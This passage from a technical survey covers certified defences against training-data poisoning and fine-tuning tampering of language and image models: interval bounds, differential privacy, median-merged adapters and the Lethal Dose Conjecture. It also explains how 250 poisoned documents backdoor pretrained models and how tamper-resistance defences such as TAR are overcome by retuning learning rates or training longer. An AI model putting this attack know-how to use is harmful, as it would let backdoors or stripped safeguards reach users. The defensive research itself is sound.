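where p is the label's predicted probability and y is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Since p − y lies between −1 and 1, the gradient can't exceed the size of hⱼ. If the frozen layers keep hⱼ within known limits for every possible input, even an arbitrary poisoned example has a bounded gradient without clipping.

### Retinal scans and steering angles

Sosnin and colleagues tested two cases of fine-tuning. In both, they froze the convolutional layers, which extract features from an image, and trained only dense layers, which combine those features.

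One network, with two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 100 units, distinguished normal from abnormal retinal scans. Its original training left out drusen, the rarest kind of abnormality. Fine-tuning then added drusen scans, which an attacker might have poisoned, in batches of 6,000 that were half drusen. If the attacker could only change labels, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy up to about 600 wrong labels per batch, or 20% of the drusen scans. If the attacker could only change pixels, the guaranteed accuracy fell below the original model's accuracy once changes larger than 0.02 affected about 500 scans.

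The original model's accuracy is a sensible threshold because an operator who doesn't fine-tune keeps that accuracy whatever the new data contain. Beyond these attack sizes, fine-tuning has a worse guarantee than not fine-tuning.

Certifying the model against backdoors that also alter the test image was much harder. Even without any poisoned data, allowing each test image to change by 0.009 reduced the guaranteed accuracy below 50%. Most of this weakness comes from the model's sensitivity to its input, which a bound on the weights can't fix.

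The other network was PilotNet, a convolutional network that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. The researchers trained it on five videos, then fine-tuned its dense layers, of 100, 50 and 10 units, on a sixth video with difficult lighting. The attacker could shift some of the sixth video's recorded angles by a limited amount. Fine-tuning reduced the error on the new video, but the guaranteed maximum error rose with the number of poisoned angles, at a rate that depended strongly on how far each angle could be shifted.

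The experiments show that certification is feasible when most of the network is frozen. Neither included a version with all layers trainable, so they don't measure how much of the guarantee is due to freezing.

### Comparison with partition ensembles

Sosnin and colleagues also compared Abstract Gradient Training with Deep Partition Aggregation, an ensemble method, on handwritten digits against an attacker who flips labels. They first compressed each image to 32 numbers, which is safe because this attacker can't change the images. Deep Partition Aggregation certified higher accuracy at every attack size they tested. Abstract Gradient Training beat an older method for linear models, but only when few labels were flipped.

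The advantage of Abstract Gradient Training is that it is faster. It computed its bounds for one model in seconds, while the ensemble of 3,000 models took about 20 hours to train.

Interval arithmetic can make the box much wider than the range an attacker can reach. In a 2025 study, Sosnin and colleagues trained a ten-weight classifier on 128 points in the plane and allowed the attacker to flip one label. Interval arithmetic took 2.2 seconds and gave ten intervals whose widths added up to 339.7. An exact optimisation of the entire training run took 54 minutes and gave a total of 15.3, which the researchers confirmed by trying every possible flip. Less than 5% of the original width therefore reflected anything the attacker could do. Exact optimisation is far too slow for large networks, but one of several faster approximations reduced the total to 207.7 in under three minutes.

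The two kinds of proof can also be combined by certifying each voter against changes in its own shard. EnsembleCert already does this for changed labels and very wide networks, and Sosnin and colleagues suggest doing the same with their method.

### The largest models so far

The largest models anyone appears to have applied this method to are three small language models, Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen-3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, 2026) used them to turn tweets into vectors, then trained a classifier on these vectors to detect hate speech. The language models stayed frozen, so the proof had to cover only the classifier's weights.

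They aimed to bound the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's average loss on new data and on its training data. They did this by computing boxes that contain every classifier training could produce if someone replaced up to k examples. A poisoning certificate needs the same boxes, but the experiments report only the resulting limits on the gap. The work therefore shows that the calculation is feasible on top of a modern language model, but not how many poisoned tweets a prediction could withstand. The bounds tightened with smaller clipping limits, and in a related test on photographs they loosened as the trained part got deeper.

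Certifying generated text this way would be much harder. Sosnin and colleagues found that the intervals are especially loose for classification among several labels, and generating each token of text is a classification among tens of thousands.

The method could also complement the safe regions of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues. If the box of reachable weights lies within such a region, no poisoning within the attacker's budget can move the weights outside it, so the operator never has to correct the model.

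### Differential privacy as a certificate

Instead of tracking where the weights could go, an operator can add enough noise to training to hide the effect of any single example. A training procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of models,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

Here ε measures privacy, not distance. Researchers developed differential privacy to stop a model from revealing whether a particular person's record was in its training data. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) showed that differential privacy also limits poisoning.

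An attacker who changes k examples can be thought of as changing them one at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so k changes multiply it by at most e^(kε). The same limit applies to the expected value of any cost that is never negative, because that expected value is the integral, over all thresholds a, of the probability that the cost exceeds a. Therefore

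e^(−kε) × clean cost ≤ poisoned cost ≤ e^(kε) × clean cost

Let the cost be 1 if the trained model complies with a specific harmful request and 0 if it refuses, so the expected cost is the probability of compliance. Suppose this probability is 1% after training on clean data and ε = 0.1.

| Changed examples | Factor e^(kε) | Highest possible probability of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.72 | 2.7% |
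| 100 | 22,026 | 100% (no guarantee) |

The bound provides strong protection against ten changes, keeps compliance below 50% for up to 39, and provides none at a hundred. With ε = 1, ten changes would already give the factor of 22,026.

These probabilities are over the noise in training. Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the data and the training procedure but not which noise the operator will draw. An operator who trains and deploys one model can't tell from the theorem whether the noise in that run was favorable. Estimating a clean probability of 1% would also take hundreds of training runs, unless the operator simply assumes it.

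Ma and colleagues' own attacks on private models did less damage than the theorem allows. The true protection may therefore be stronger than the formula implies, or a more damaging attack may exist.

Differentially private neural networks are usually trained with DP-SGD, a version of gradient descent that clips each example's gradient to a maximum length C and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes experiments in which DP-SGD weakened poisoning attacks. Poisoned gradients tended to be longer than clean ones and to point in different directions, so clipping and noise affected them more.

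DP-SGD satisfies only a weaker definition, in which the inequality above has an extra term δ on the right-hand side. For a cost between 0 and 1, the limit after k changes becomes

poisoned cost ≤ e^(kε) × clean cost + δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the second term is only 0.00016 for ten changes. For a hundred it is 2.1, so there is no guarantee even if clean training never produces a harmful model.

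A procedure satisfies the weaker definition for many pairs of ε and δ at once. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* uses the entire curve of these pairs instead of a single one, and analyses insertions and deletions separately. It improved on an earlier certificate for DP-SGD with the same noise. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, instead randomise the data, training on random subsets with noisy features and labels. Their certificates can account for how many examples the attacker changes, how far each one moves and how much the test input changes, but they don't cover inserted or deleted examples.

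### Trainable parameters and noise

DP-SGD adds independent noise to every trainable parameter. If the noise has standard deviation σC for each of p parameters, the whole noise vector has a length of about

σC√p

The sum of b clipped gradients has length at most bC, regardless of p. Training more parameters therefore adds noise without raising the limit on the useful signal.

For the 4096 by 4096 matrix from the beginning, the noise has length 4,096σC in full fine-tuning and 256σC with a rank-8 adapter. With σ = 1 and batches of 1,000, the noise in full fine-tuning is at least four times as long as the summed gradient, while with the adapter it can be as short as about a quarter of the gradient's length.

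For a given σ, ε and δ don't depend on p, so freezing parameters doesn't directly improve the certificate, but it lets the model learn more under the same one. With the adapter, the operator could instead make σ 16 times larger, which would give the same total noise as full fine-tuning and a much smaller ε. Measuring noise by its length probably overstates the benefit of freezing, since noise in directions that hardly affect the output does little harm. As the tool-calling experiment showed, a smaller trainable set may also learn less from clean data.

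### Attackers who react during training

Some systems keep learning from user feedback after release, so an attacker can watch how the model changes and use that to choose the next poisoned example. Abstract Gradient Training computes its box by assuming the worst n examples in every batch, so the box remains valid against such an attacker if the clean data and their order are fixed. The theorem of Ma and colleagues does not directly cover this attacker, who could learn about the noise from the changing weights.

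Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, prove a limit for this situation. They assume that each incoming example is poisoned with a fixed probability γ and that the attacker must choose it from a known, limited set. The attacker wants to maximise the long-run average of some quantity ℓ(θ), such as the model's error. For any function λ of the weights, that average is at most

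the maximum over θ and z of: ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)

where z is the attacker's example and θ′ the weights after the next update. The proof works because the changes in λ cancel out over a long run, which leaves only ℓ. The difficulty is to find a λ that makes the maximum small and easy to compute.

Take a model that estimates the mean of a stream of numbers by moving a fraction η of the way towards each new one, and an attacker who wants a high estimate, so that ℓ(θ) = θ. Choosing λ(θ) = θ/η makes every term with θ cancel, and the limit becomes

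(1 − γ) × clean mean + γ × largest permitted value

If 1% of the numbers are poisoned, no number can exceed 100, and the clean numbers have a mean of 0, then the long-run average estimate is at most 1, no matter when the attacker inserts the poisoned ones.

Bose and colleagues derived such limits for mean estimation and linear classifiers, and left other learning algorithms to future work. The closest case to fine-tuning a language model would be training a linear classifier on the model's frozen features.

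## Breakdown points and robust learning on frozen features

The limit on the running average in the last example holds only because no number can exceed 100. Without that cap, one poisoned number can move the average as far as the attacker likes. Robust statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with bad data, develops estimates without this weakness. It suggests another use for frozen layers, which is to keep the features fixed and make whatever learns from them hard to corrupt.

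### How much bad data an estimate survives

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of the data that someone has to alter to drive the estimate arbitrarily far from its clean value. For an estimate T and n data points x, it is

(1/n) × the smallest k for which altering k points can make |T(x′) − T(x)| as large as one likes

*Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) credits Frank Hampel with introducing the breakdown point in 1968, and David Donoho and Peter Huber with this finite-sample version in 1983. Altering a point counts as one change in this version but as two in ℬᵣ(D).

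Take the five values 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and let an attacker replace the smallest ones with a million.

| Values replaced | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | about 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 2 | about 400,000 | 1.2 |
| 3 | about 600,000 | 1,000,000 |

A single bad value can move the mean arbitrarily far, so the mean of n values has a breakdown point of 1/n. The median stays within the range of the good values as long as fewer than half of the values are bad, so with 101 values it can withstand 50 bad ones.

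An estimate cannot have a breakdown point above one half if adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to the estimate. Suppose three of six values lie near 1 and the other three near 1,001. Either group could be the clean data, and no single estimate is close to both.

An estimator that ignores the data and always returns the same number has a breakdown point of 1. Davies and Gather give another example, a least-squares fit cut off at −n and n, where n is the number of data points. Bad data can't push the estimate outside that range, so it never formally breaks down. But with 10,000 data points, a single bad one could still move it from 2 to 10,000. A fully frozen model has a breakdown point of 1 because it never changes, and a model with a hard limit on the size of its update has one because the limit bounds how far it can move. A high breakdown point is therefore weak evidence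 of safety unless we also know how far the estimate can move before it breaks down.

### Few trainable weights, one bad example

Freezing most of a model doesn't make the remaining trainable weights robust to poisoned data. In the earlier two-dimensional example, training could change only one weight, yet one poisoned target among 101 examples could move that weight to any value. Least squares on frozen features has a breakdown point of 1/n however many weights it fits.

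The weakness comes from the squared error, because an example's pull on the fit grows with its error. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that when estimating the centre of a set of numbers, the breakdown point is 1/2 if the pull is bounded, symmetric and never weakens with distance. The absolute error meets these conditions, and minimising it gives the median.

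But limiting the effect of the error isn't enough if the attacker can also choose the feature. Suppose a model predicts wh, where h is a frozen feature and w the only trainable weight, and training minimises the total absolute error. A hundred clean examples have h = 1 and target 1, so w = 1. The attacker adds one example with h = 200 and target −1,000. The total error is now

100 × |1 − w| + 200 × |−5 − w|

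and its minimum is at w = −5. The one poisoned example pulls on w with a force of 200, twice as hard as all the clean examples together. An encoder (the frozen part that turns inputs into features) can prevent this if it scales every output to length 1. With a single weight, the attacker would then need at least 100 poisoned examples to match the 100 clean ones.

Classifiers have a similar problem. Wang, Zou and Jia (2024) illustrate in *FCert* how one poisoned image can shift the boundary of a linear classifier on frozen features so that it labels a dog as a cat. The poisoned image can even have the correct label, if the attacker has altered it slightly so that the encoder places it near the dog.

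An operator can also make training more robust by replacing the average gradient of each batch with the median of each entry. If fewer than half of the examples in the batch are poisoned, every entry of the step lies within the range of the clean gradients. This guarantee covers only one step at a time, because earlier poison may already have shifted the weights at which the model computes those clean gradients. The median also discards information that appears in few examples. If only a tenth of the examples have a nonzero gradient for some weight, the median gradient for that weight is zero. Other robust methods rely on assumptions about the clean data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) describes one of them, Sever, as provably approximating the clean model for certain distributions of clean data.

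### Merging adapters by their median

The same idea works on finished adapters. The operator splits the data into S shards by hashing, as for a vote, and trains one LoRA adapter on each. The operator then merges the adapters into one, taking the median of each entry of the weight update across the adapters, instead of keeping all S models.

Suppose S is odd and poison reaches fewer than half of the shards. For each entry, at least (S + 1)/2 of the S adapter values are no larger than their median. Fewer than (S + 1)/2 adapters are corrupted, so at least one of these values comes from an uncorrupted adapter. By the same argument, at least one uncorrupted adapter has a value no smaller than the median. Every merged weight therefore lies within the range of the uncorrupted adapters' values for that entry, whatever the corrupted adapters contain.

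The operator can't tell which adapters were trained on clean shards, but can still calculate a range that contains the median clean training would have produced. Changing r of the S values moves the median by at most r places in the sorted list. With 21 adapters and three poisoned shards, that median lies between the 8th and 14th smallest of the values the operator sees.

This guarantee gets weaker as the number of merged weights grows. If poison can move each of p entries by up to δ, the whole update can move by

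δ√p

A 4096 by 4096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, so even with δ = 0.0001 the distance can reach 0.41. For five such matrices it can reach 0.92. In the *Safety Anchor* experiments, a model only 0.88 from its aligned weights gave harmful answers 73% of the time. Low rank doesn't rule out the worst case. A matrix with the same large number in every entry has rank one, and a few such adapters would push every median in the same direction. Freezing does help, because only the matrices with adapters add to the distance. Adapting 4 matrices instead of 200 of the same size makes the bound about seven times smaller.

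Bounding every weight within a small range doesn't certify what the model does. Suppose a model has two weights, each merged by taking the median across adapters, and it complies with a harmful request when their sum exceeds 1.5. Two honest adapters, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each sum to 1, so the model refuses with either one. Adding a poisoned adapter, (1, 1), makes both medians 1, so the merged weights sum to 2 and the model complies. Each merged weight is within the honest range, but neither honest adapter has both weights at 1.

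A proof about behaviour would have to show that the output stays the same for every combination of weights within the calculated ranges. The interval methods from the previous section could be used for this, but their bounds become very loose in deep networks. The median can also fail without an attack. If three adapters trained on clean data are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), their coordinate-wise median is zero, so merging them leaves the model unchanged.

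### Why the median needs the product

The operator has to compute the product BA for each adapter before taking medians, because many pairs of B and A give the same update.

| | B | A | BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Adapter 2 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Adapter 3 | −2 | −3 | 6 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 6 |

All three adapters make the same change to the model, and the median of their products BA is 6. The separate medians of B and A are both 1, so their product is 1, which is outside the honest range. However, the median of several low-rank matrices usually isn't low-rank, so an operator who multiplies first can no longer store the result as a small adapter. Giving every shard the same frozen A would also remove the ambiguity, but the guarantee would then cover the entries of B, not those of BA.

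Some real systems have a related weakness. In federated training, clients train on their own data and send only their updates to a central server. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that some federated LoRA systems check and combine the two factors separately and never examine their product. A malicious client can then submit factors that each look normal but still corrupt the shared model. This client is more powerful than an attacker who only supplies training examples, because it chooses the weights directly.

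### A certified classifier on a frozen encoder

If the whole encoder stays frozen, the operator can avoid merging weights altogether and build a robust classifier out of distances. FCert does this for tasks with only a few labelled examples per class. It trains no weights. To classify an input, it takes four steps:

1. Run the frozen encoder on the input and on the K labelled examples of each class.
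2. Measure the distance from the input's feature vector to that of each example.
3. Within each class, drop the K′ smallest and K′ largest distances and average the rest.
4. Output the class with the smallest average.

The certificate follows from the fact that one poisoned example changes only one distance. Sort the distances for a class as d(1) ≤ d(2) ≤ … ≤ d(K). An attacker who replaces T examples of the winning class does the most damage by turning its T smallest distances into very large ones. The average then moves up by T places in the list, to at most

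[d(K′ + 1 + T) + … + d(K − K′ + T)] / (K − 2K′)

In the worst case for a rival class, the average instead moves down by T places. FCert checks every way of splitting the attacker's budget between the winner and a rival. The prediction is safe if, for every split, the winner's highest possible average is below the rival's lowest. The budget can't exceed K′, because beyond that the attacker controls some of the distances that remain in the average.

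Suppose the distances from a photo to five dog examples are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and to five cat examples 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. With K′ = 2, only the middle distance in each class counts, so the photo is classified as "dog" because 3 is smaller than 7. Replacing two dog examples can raise the dog distance to at most 5, and replacing two cat examples can lower the cat distance to at least 5. Replacing one of each can change the distances to 4 and 6. The dog distance remains smaller in every case, so the certificate covers two replacements. By replacing three dog examples, an attacker could make the middle dog distance arbitrarily large.

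Wang and colleagues prove that this radius is exact, meaning that some attack with one more replacement changes the prediction or forces a tie. In their tests with features from two large image encoders, FCert was about as accurate on clean data as standard methods. Its certified accuracy, which holds for every attack within the budget, was higher than the accuracy of ordinary linear classifiers under one particular attack. On bird photos, setting up the classifier took 7.6 milliseconds per test image, compared with 284 for an ensemble of 1,000 classifiers trained on random subsets. FCert also worked for sorting newsgroup posts by topic, using text features from Google's and OpenAI's commercial APIs.

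The certificate assumes that the encoder is clean, that the attacker can't alter the test input, and that the number of examples per class is fixed. It covers labels, not generated text, so the natural use for a language model would be a classifier that flags harmful requests from the frozen model's activations. The certificate could then cover the classifier's decision, but not the model's own answer.

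### Adding the names of the classes

Some encoders process both images and text. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, places a photo of a dog close to the words "a photo of a dog". This gives a defender information that no poisoned example can touch. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, use it in a method called LeFCert. The score for each class, where lower is better, is

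(trimmed sum of distances from the input to the examples) + λ × (trimmed mean distance from the examples to the class name) × (distance from the input to the class name)

"Trimmed" means that LeFCert drops the largest and smallest distances, as FCert does. Poisoned examples affect only the two trimmed quantities, so the same shifting argument gives upper and lower limits on the score. When λ = 0, LeFCert reduces to FCert.

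The text is supposed to count for more when the examples lie close to the class name, but the formula gives it more weight as the examples move away. The proof holds either way, though a different weighting might work better.

The next table gives the percentage of test images that each method classified correctly with a certificate. Each task had 50 examples, ten for each of five classes, and the attacker could replace the stated number of them.

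| Image dataset | Method | 0 replaced | 1 replaced | 3 replaced | 5 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS (everyday objects) | Partition vote | 88 | 86 | 60 | 0 |
| CIFAR-FS | FCert | 88 | 84 | 72 | 0 |
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert | 98 | 98 | 96 | 0 |
| Tiered-ImageNet (many kinds of object) | Partition vote | 88 | 82 | 66 | 0 |
| Tiered-ImageNet | FCert | 92 | 88 | 70 | 0 |
| Tiered-ImageNet | LeFCert | 98 | 96 | 92 | 0 |
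| CUB200-2011 (bird species) | Partition vote | 94 | 92 | 66 | 0 |
| CUB200-2011 | FCert | 96 | 88 | 66 | 0 |
| CUB200-2011 | LeFCert | 96 | 94 | 84 | 0 |

Each percentage comes from only 50 test images, so two points equal one image. LeFCert's lead at three replacements is much larger than that on all three datasets. It would also be useful to compare LeFCert with a classifier that uses the class names and ignores the examples. Poisoned examples could not affect this classifier, so its certified accuracy would equal its ordinary accuracy at any poisoning budget.

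None of the certificates hold at five replacements, because the attacker can put all five into one class and so control half of its examples. The breakdown point of one half applies to each class separately. For the whole dataset it is only 5 out of 50, and it would be smaller with more classes.

A variant of LeFCert avoids this limit by assuming a weaker attacker, who can alter images only slightly. It adds random noise to each image many times and averages the resulting features, which guarantees that a change of length 0.1 in an image moves its features by at most 0.08. With an added denoising step, the variant certified 48% of Tiered-ImageNet images against seven altered examples. The guarantee strictly requires an average over all possible noise, which Lai and colleagues estimated from 1,000 samples. The test also took about an hour, compared with 5.5 seconds for plain LeFCert.

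### Attacks on a fixed encoder

These certificates need a robust classifier as well as a frozen encoder, but freezing alone also makes some attacks harder. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, measured this for attacks that aim to lower overall accuracy. In one test, the attacker slightly changed every training image to stop a model from learning anything useful. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, with encoders pretrained on either CIFAR-10 or the larger ImageNet collection.

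| What training could change | CIFAR-10 encoder, clean data | CIFAR-10 encoder, poisoned data | ImageNet encoder, clean data | ImageNet encoder, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, from a random start | 94.8 | 19.9 | 94.4 | 18.9 |
| All layers, from the pretrained encoder | 95.2 | 68.8 | 95.1 | 66.1 |
| Only a final linear layer | 89.7 | 82.2 | 93.0 | 85.2 |

The second and third rows start from the same encoder, so comparing them gives one of the cleaner measurements of what freezing does. Freezing cut the loss of accuracy from more than 26 points to about 8, but it also lowered accuracy on clean data by 2 to 5.5 points.

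The result was very different when the attacker could add images with unrestricted content. Adding 1,500 of them to the 50,000 clean images lowered accuracy by 30 points with the frozen CIFAR-10 encoder and by 39 with the ImageNet one. The added images looked like noise, and their pixel values were at least a hundred times larger than normal. When the attacker had to keep pixel values within the normal range and the images close to real photos, the losses fell to 2.5 and 4.4 points. In a stronger attack, the attacker first computed harmful features and then searched for images that produce them. This lowered accuracy by about 6 and 7 points after the researchers removed obvious outliers.

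A fixed encoder therefore seems to protect mainly because attackers struggle to find ordinary-looking images that produce harmful feature vectors. An operator should also check the range of the inputs. The experiments don't prove that the protection holds, and a later attack may be better at finding such images. They also leave out attacks on a single chosen input, which may be easier because the attacker needs only a few images that the encoder places near that input.

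### How much poison any defence can take

Each certificate so far applies to one method, whereas the Lethal Dose Conjecture proposes a limit for all defences. Suppose that even the most data-efficient way of learning a task needs n clean examples to get a particular input right. According to the conjecture, no defence trained on N examples can reliably get that input right once the number of poisoned examples among them exceeds a constant multiple of N/n.

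For N = 50,000 and n = 100, N/n is 500, or 1% of the data. With that many poisoned examples, a random sample of 100 contains one on average and is completely clean only about 37% of the time. If learning the task takes 100 examples, it becomes hard to find 100 trustworthy ones.

A more general argument starts with two possible sources of data, U and V, for which the right answer to the input differs. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that U and V give to any event involving a single example. A learner needs at least a constant times 1/δ clean examples to tell the sources apart, while an attacker can make N examples from U look exactly like N examples from V by changing an average of δN of them. Tasks that take more examples to learn can therefore be spoiled by poisoning a smaller fraction of the data. If δ is 0.01, for example, the learner needs on the order of 100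 examples and the attacker has to change 1% of the dataset.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for several simple kinds of task. One is the ideal case of freezing, in which a perfect encoder already groups all inputs by class and the learner only has to match labels to groups. With k classes, learning the labels still takes on the order of k examples, because the learner has to see the label it needs at least once. Even with perfect features, an attacker can defeat any defence by poisoning on the order of N/k of the N training examples, roughly the size of one class. For 50,000 examples in ten equal classes, FCert could tolerate at most 2,499 replacements, just under half of one class and within a constant factor of this limit.

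If the conjecture is true, voting over shards is also close to the best possible defence. With 500 shards of 100 examples each, N/n is 500, and a unanimous vote tolerates 249 changes, which is the median radius in the tool-calling experiment. A stronger certificate would then require voters that can learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the voters on randomly altered copies of their images. On CIFAR-10, the voters reached the same accuracy with half the data, and the vote tolerated about twice as much poison. On traffic signs, they needed a quarter to a third of the data, and the vote tolerated more than three times as much poison.

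Freezing should help in the same way, but only if it lowers n. If good frozen features reduce n from 100 to 20, N/n rises from 500 to 2,500. If freezing keeps the model from learning the task properly and n rises to 250, N/n falls to 200. Both effects seem to have occurred in the earlier experiments. Levine and Feizi's shared image features enlarged the certified radius, while frozen layers in the tool-calling models reduced it. Freezing is more likely to help when examples are scarce. In the FCert experiments, fine-tuning the whole encoder on a handful of images sometimes gave poor accuracy because the encoder overfitted.

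### Why more clean data doesn't dilute the poison

The conjecture implies that a larger dataset can tolerate more poisoned examples, because N/n grows with N. The experiments of Souly and colleagues seem to conflict with this, since about the same number of poisoned examples worked regardless of the amount of clean data.

Their main evidence comes from 72 models of four sizes, which they pretrained from scratch. Half of these models received about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest of them saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Yet 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor at every size. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, rose by more than 200 in the triggered outputs, well above the rise of 50 that is enough for noticeable damage. With 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor appeared at about the same stage of training in every model. Souly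 and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned documents by clean text.

These results don't contradict the conjecture, because the models had no defence. In ordinary training, one model is trained on every poisoned example, and clean examples without the trigger do little to correct what it learns about the trigger. A vote uses the extra clean data. The table shows the most changes that a unanimous vote can withstand if each shard needs 100 examples.

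| Training examples | Shards | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 49 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 499 |

An attacker with 250 poisoned examples could overturn the vote in the first two cases but not in the third. Without a vote, the same examples might well succeed in all three. Clean data protects an operator only if the training method prevents the poisoned examples from affecting most of what the model learns from the clean ones.

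Data efficiency strengthens an ensemble's vote, but it can also help an attacker, because a model that learns a task from 20 examples may also learn a backdoor from 20. The attacker then needs fewer poisoned examples to compromise an undefended model. In an ensemble, each poisoned example still gives the attacker only one vote.

Splitting is much less useful for pretraining. A capable language model may need most of the text its developer can collect, so n would be close to N and, under the conjecture, there would be almost no tolerance for poisoned data. Fine-tuning on frozen features has a small n only because most of the learning has already happened in pretraining, where 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

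It is unclear how often such a backdoor would survive in a finished product. Souly and colleagues did not test whether theirs persisted through realistic safety training, and they describe earlier findings as inconclusive. They also studied only simple backdoors, and more complex behaviour might require more poisoned examples. In one experiment, they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, which gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Clean training does not change layers that an operator has frozen, so it would not weaken any part of a backdoor stored in them.

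## When the attacker holds the weights

Someone who downloads an open-weight model writes their own training code, so they can ignore frozen layers, projectors and votes. The permitted set Θ then contains every possible setting of the weights, including harmful ones.

Certificates against poisoned data also fail because the attacker chooses the whole dataset. If the clean dataset D has 1,000 examples and the attacker trains on 100 harmful ones instead, the two datasets differ by 1,100 examples. A vote over shards of D could certify at most 500 changes, even with a single example in each shard.

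The developer can still try to make harmful training slow or expensive. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that this protection is limited, because an attacker with a large fraction of the original pretraining compute could train their own model without safeguards.

### Recovery time

Recovery time is the number of updates an attack needs before the model's loss on harmful examples falls to a chosen threshold ε. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define it as

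τ(θ; A) = the smallest t for which E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε

where θ stands for the released weights, θₜ for the weights after t updates, and L for the harmful loss. The attack A specifies which parameters to train, the optimiser, the learning rate and how to draw examples. The expectation E averages over any randomness in the attack. If the loss never reaches ε, the recovery time is infinite.

Suppose a model has a single weight a, released at 0, and its harmful loss is ½(a − 1)². Each update with learning rate η multiplies the distance between a and 1 by 1 − η. An attacker needs 230 updates to bring the loss from 0.5 to 0.005 with η = 0.01, four with η = 0.5, and one with η = 1. A tester who tried only η = 0.01 would greatly overestimate the model's resistance.

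A certificate of resistance is therefore a number B with

B ≤ τ(θ; A) for every attack A in a stated family

This certificate has to hold for every attack in the family, including the fastest, whereas the earlier ones had to hold for every dataset within a budget. An experiment can only show that recovery takes at most a certain number of updates. Recovery time also doesn't include the compute each update takes, which matters if an attack makes the model larger.

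### Training against simulated attacks

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), developed by Tamirisa and colleagues, was an early attempt to lengthen recovery time. It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. It repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjusts the original weights so that the safeguard better survives the attack. A second loss term preserves the model's general ability.

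TAR's effectiveness depended heavily on the choice of loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR to raise the simulated attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply for a few steps, after which the attacker recovered quickly. To protect against the relearning of dangerous knowledge, they instead made the attacked model's predictions as uncertain as possible, which hindered the simulated attacker throughout its run. They tested TAR against up to 26 attacks and reported resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

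*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Qi and colleagues later overturned the original favourable conclusions about TAR and another defence, RepNoise, by changing details such as the random seed, the learning-rate schedule or the fine-tuning data.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how many training steps a model needed to score 60% on a test of hazardous biology knowledge. At the lowest of five learning rates, the TAR model still scored only 31% after 510 steps. At the other four, it reached 60% after an average of 66 to 126 steps, compared with 10 to 30 for an undefended Llama-3.1-8B. TAR slowed the attack by a factor of about three to seven at those four rates, and part of that may come from its lower starting score (29%, against 48% for the undefended model).

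An attacker can also train for longer. Zloczower and colleagues built each of six defences, not including TAR, into four models. They fine-tuned each defended model for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples, at each of three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models ended within 0.013 of the undefended one.

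There were exceptions. A defence called VAA kept harmfulness low on one model, Zephyr-7B, at every checkpoint, and in several other runs the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability. Zloczower and colleagues reviewed fifteen defences and found that each assumes a limited attacker, such as one who changes the weights only slightly or trains for only a few steps. The attacker decides how long to train after release, when the developer can no longer change the defence.

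### How curvature slows training

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues looked for a mathematically grounded way to slow training. According to standard theorems, the number of steps gradient descent needs depends on how far the weights have to move and on the curvature of the loss, which is how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. Distance offers little protection, because pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for most tasks. Developers could also look for weights from which gradient descent cannot escape, but these are rare and hard to find, so the remaining option is curvature.

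Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and the loss is

½(10,000u² + v²)

Each update multiplies u by 1 − 10,000η and v by 1 − η. If η is above 0.0002, u grows in magnitude at every step and training diverges. At η = 0.0001, v shrinks by 0.01% per step and takes about 46,000 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value. Without the steep direction, the attacker could set η to 1 and bring v to zero in one step.

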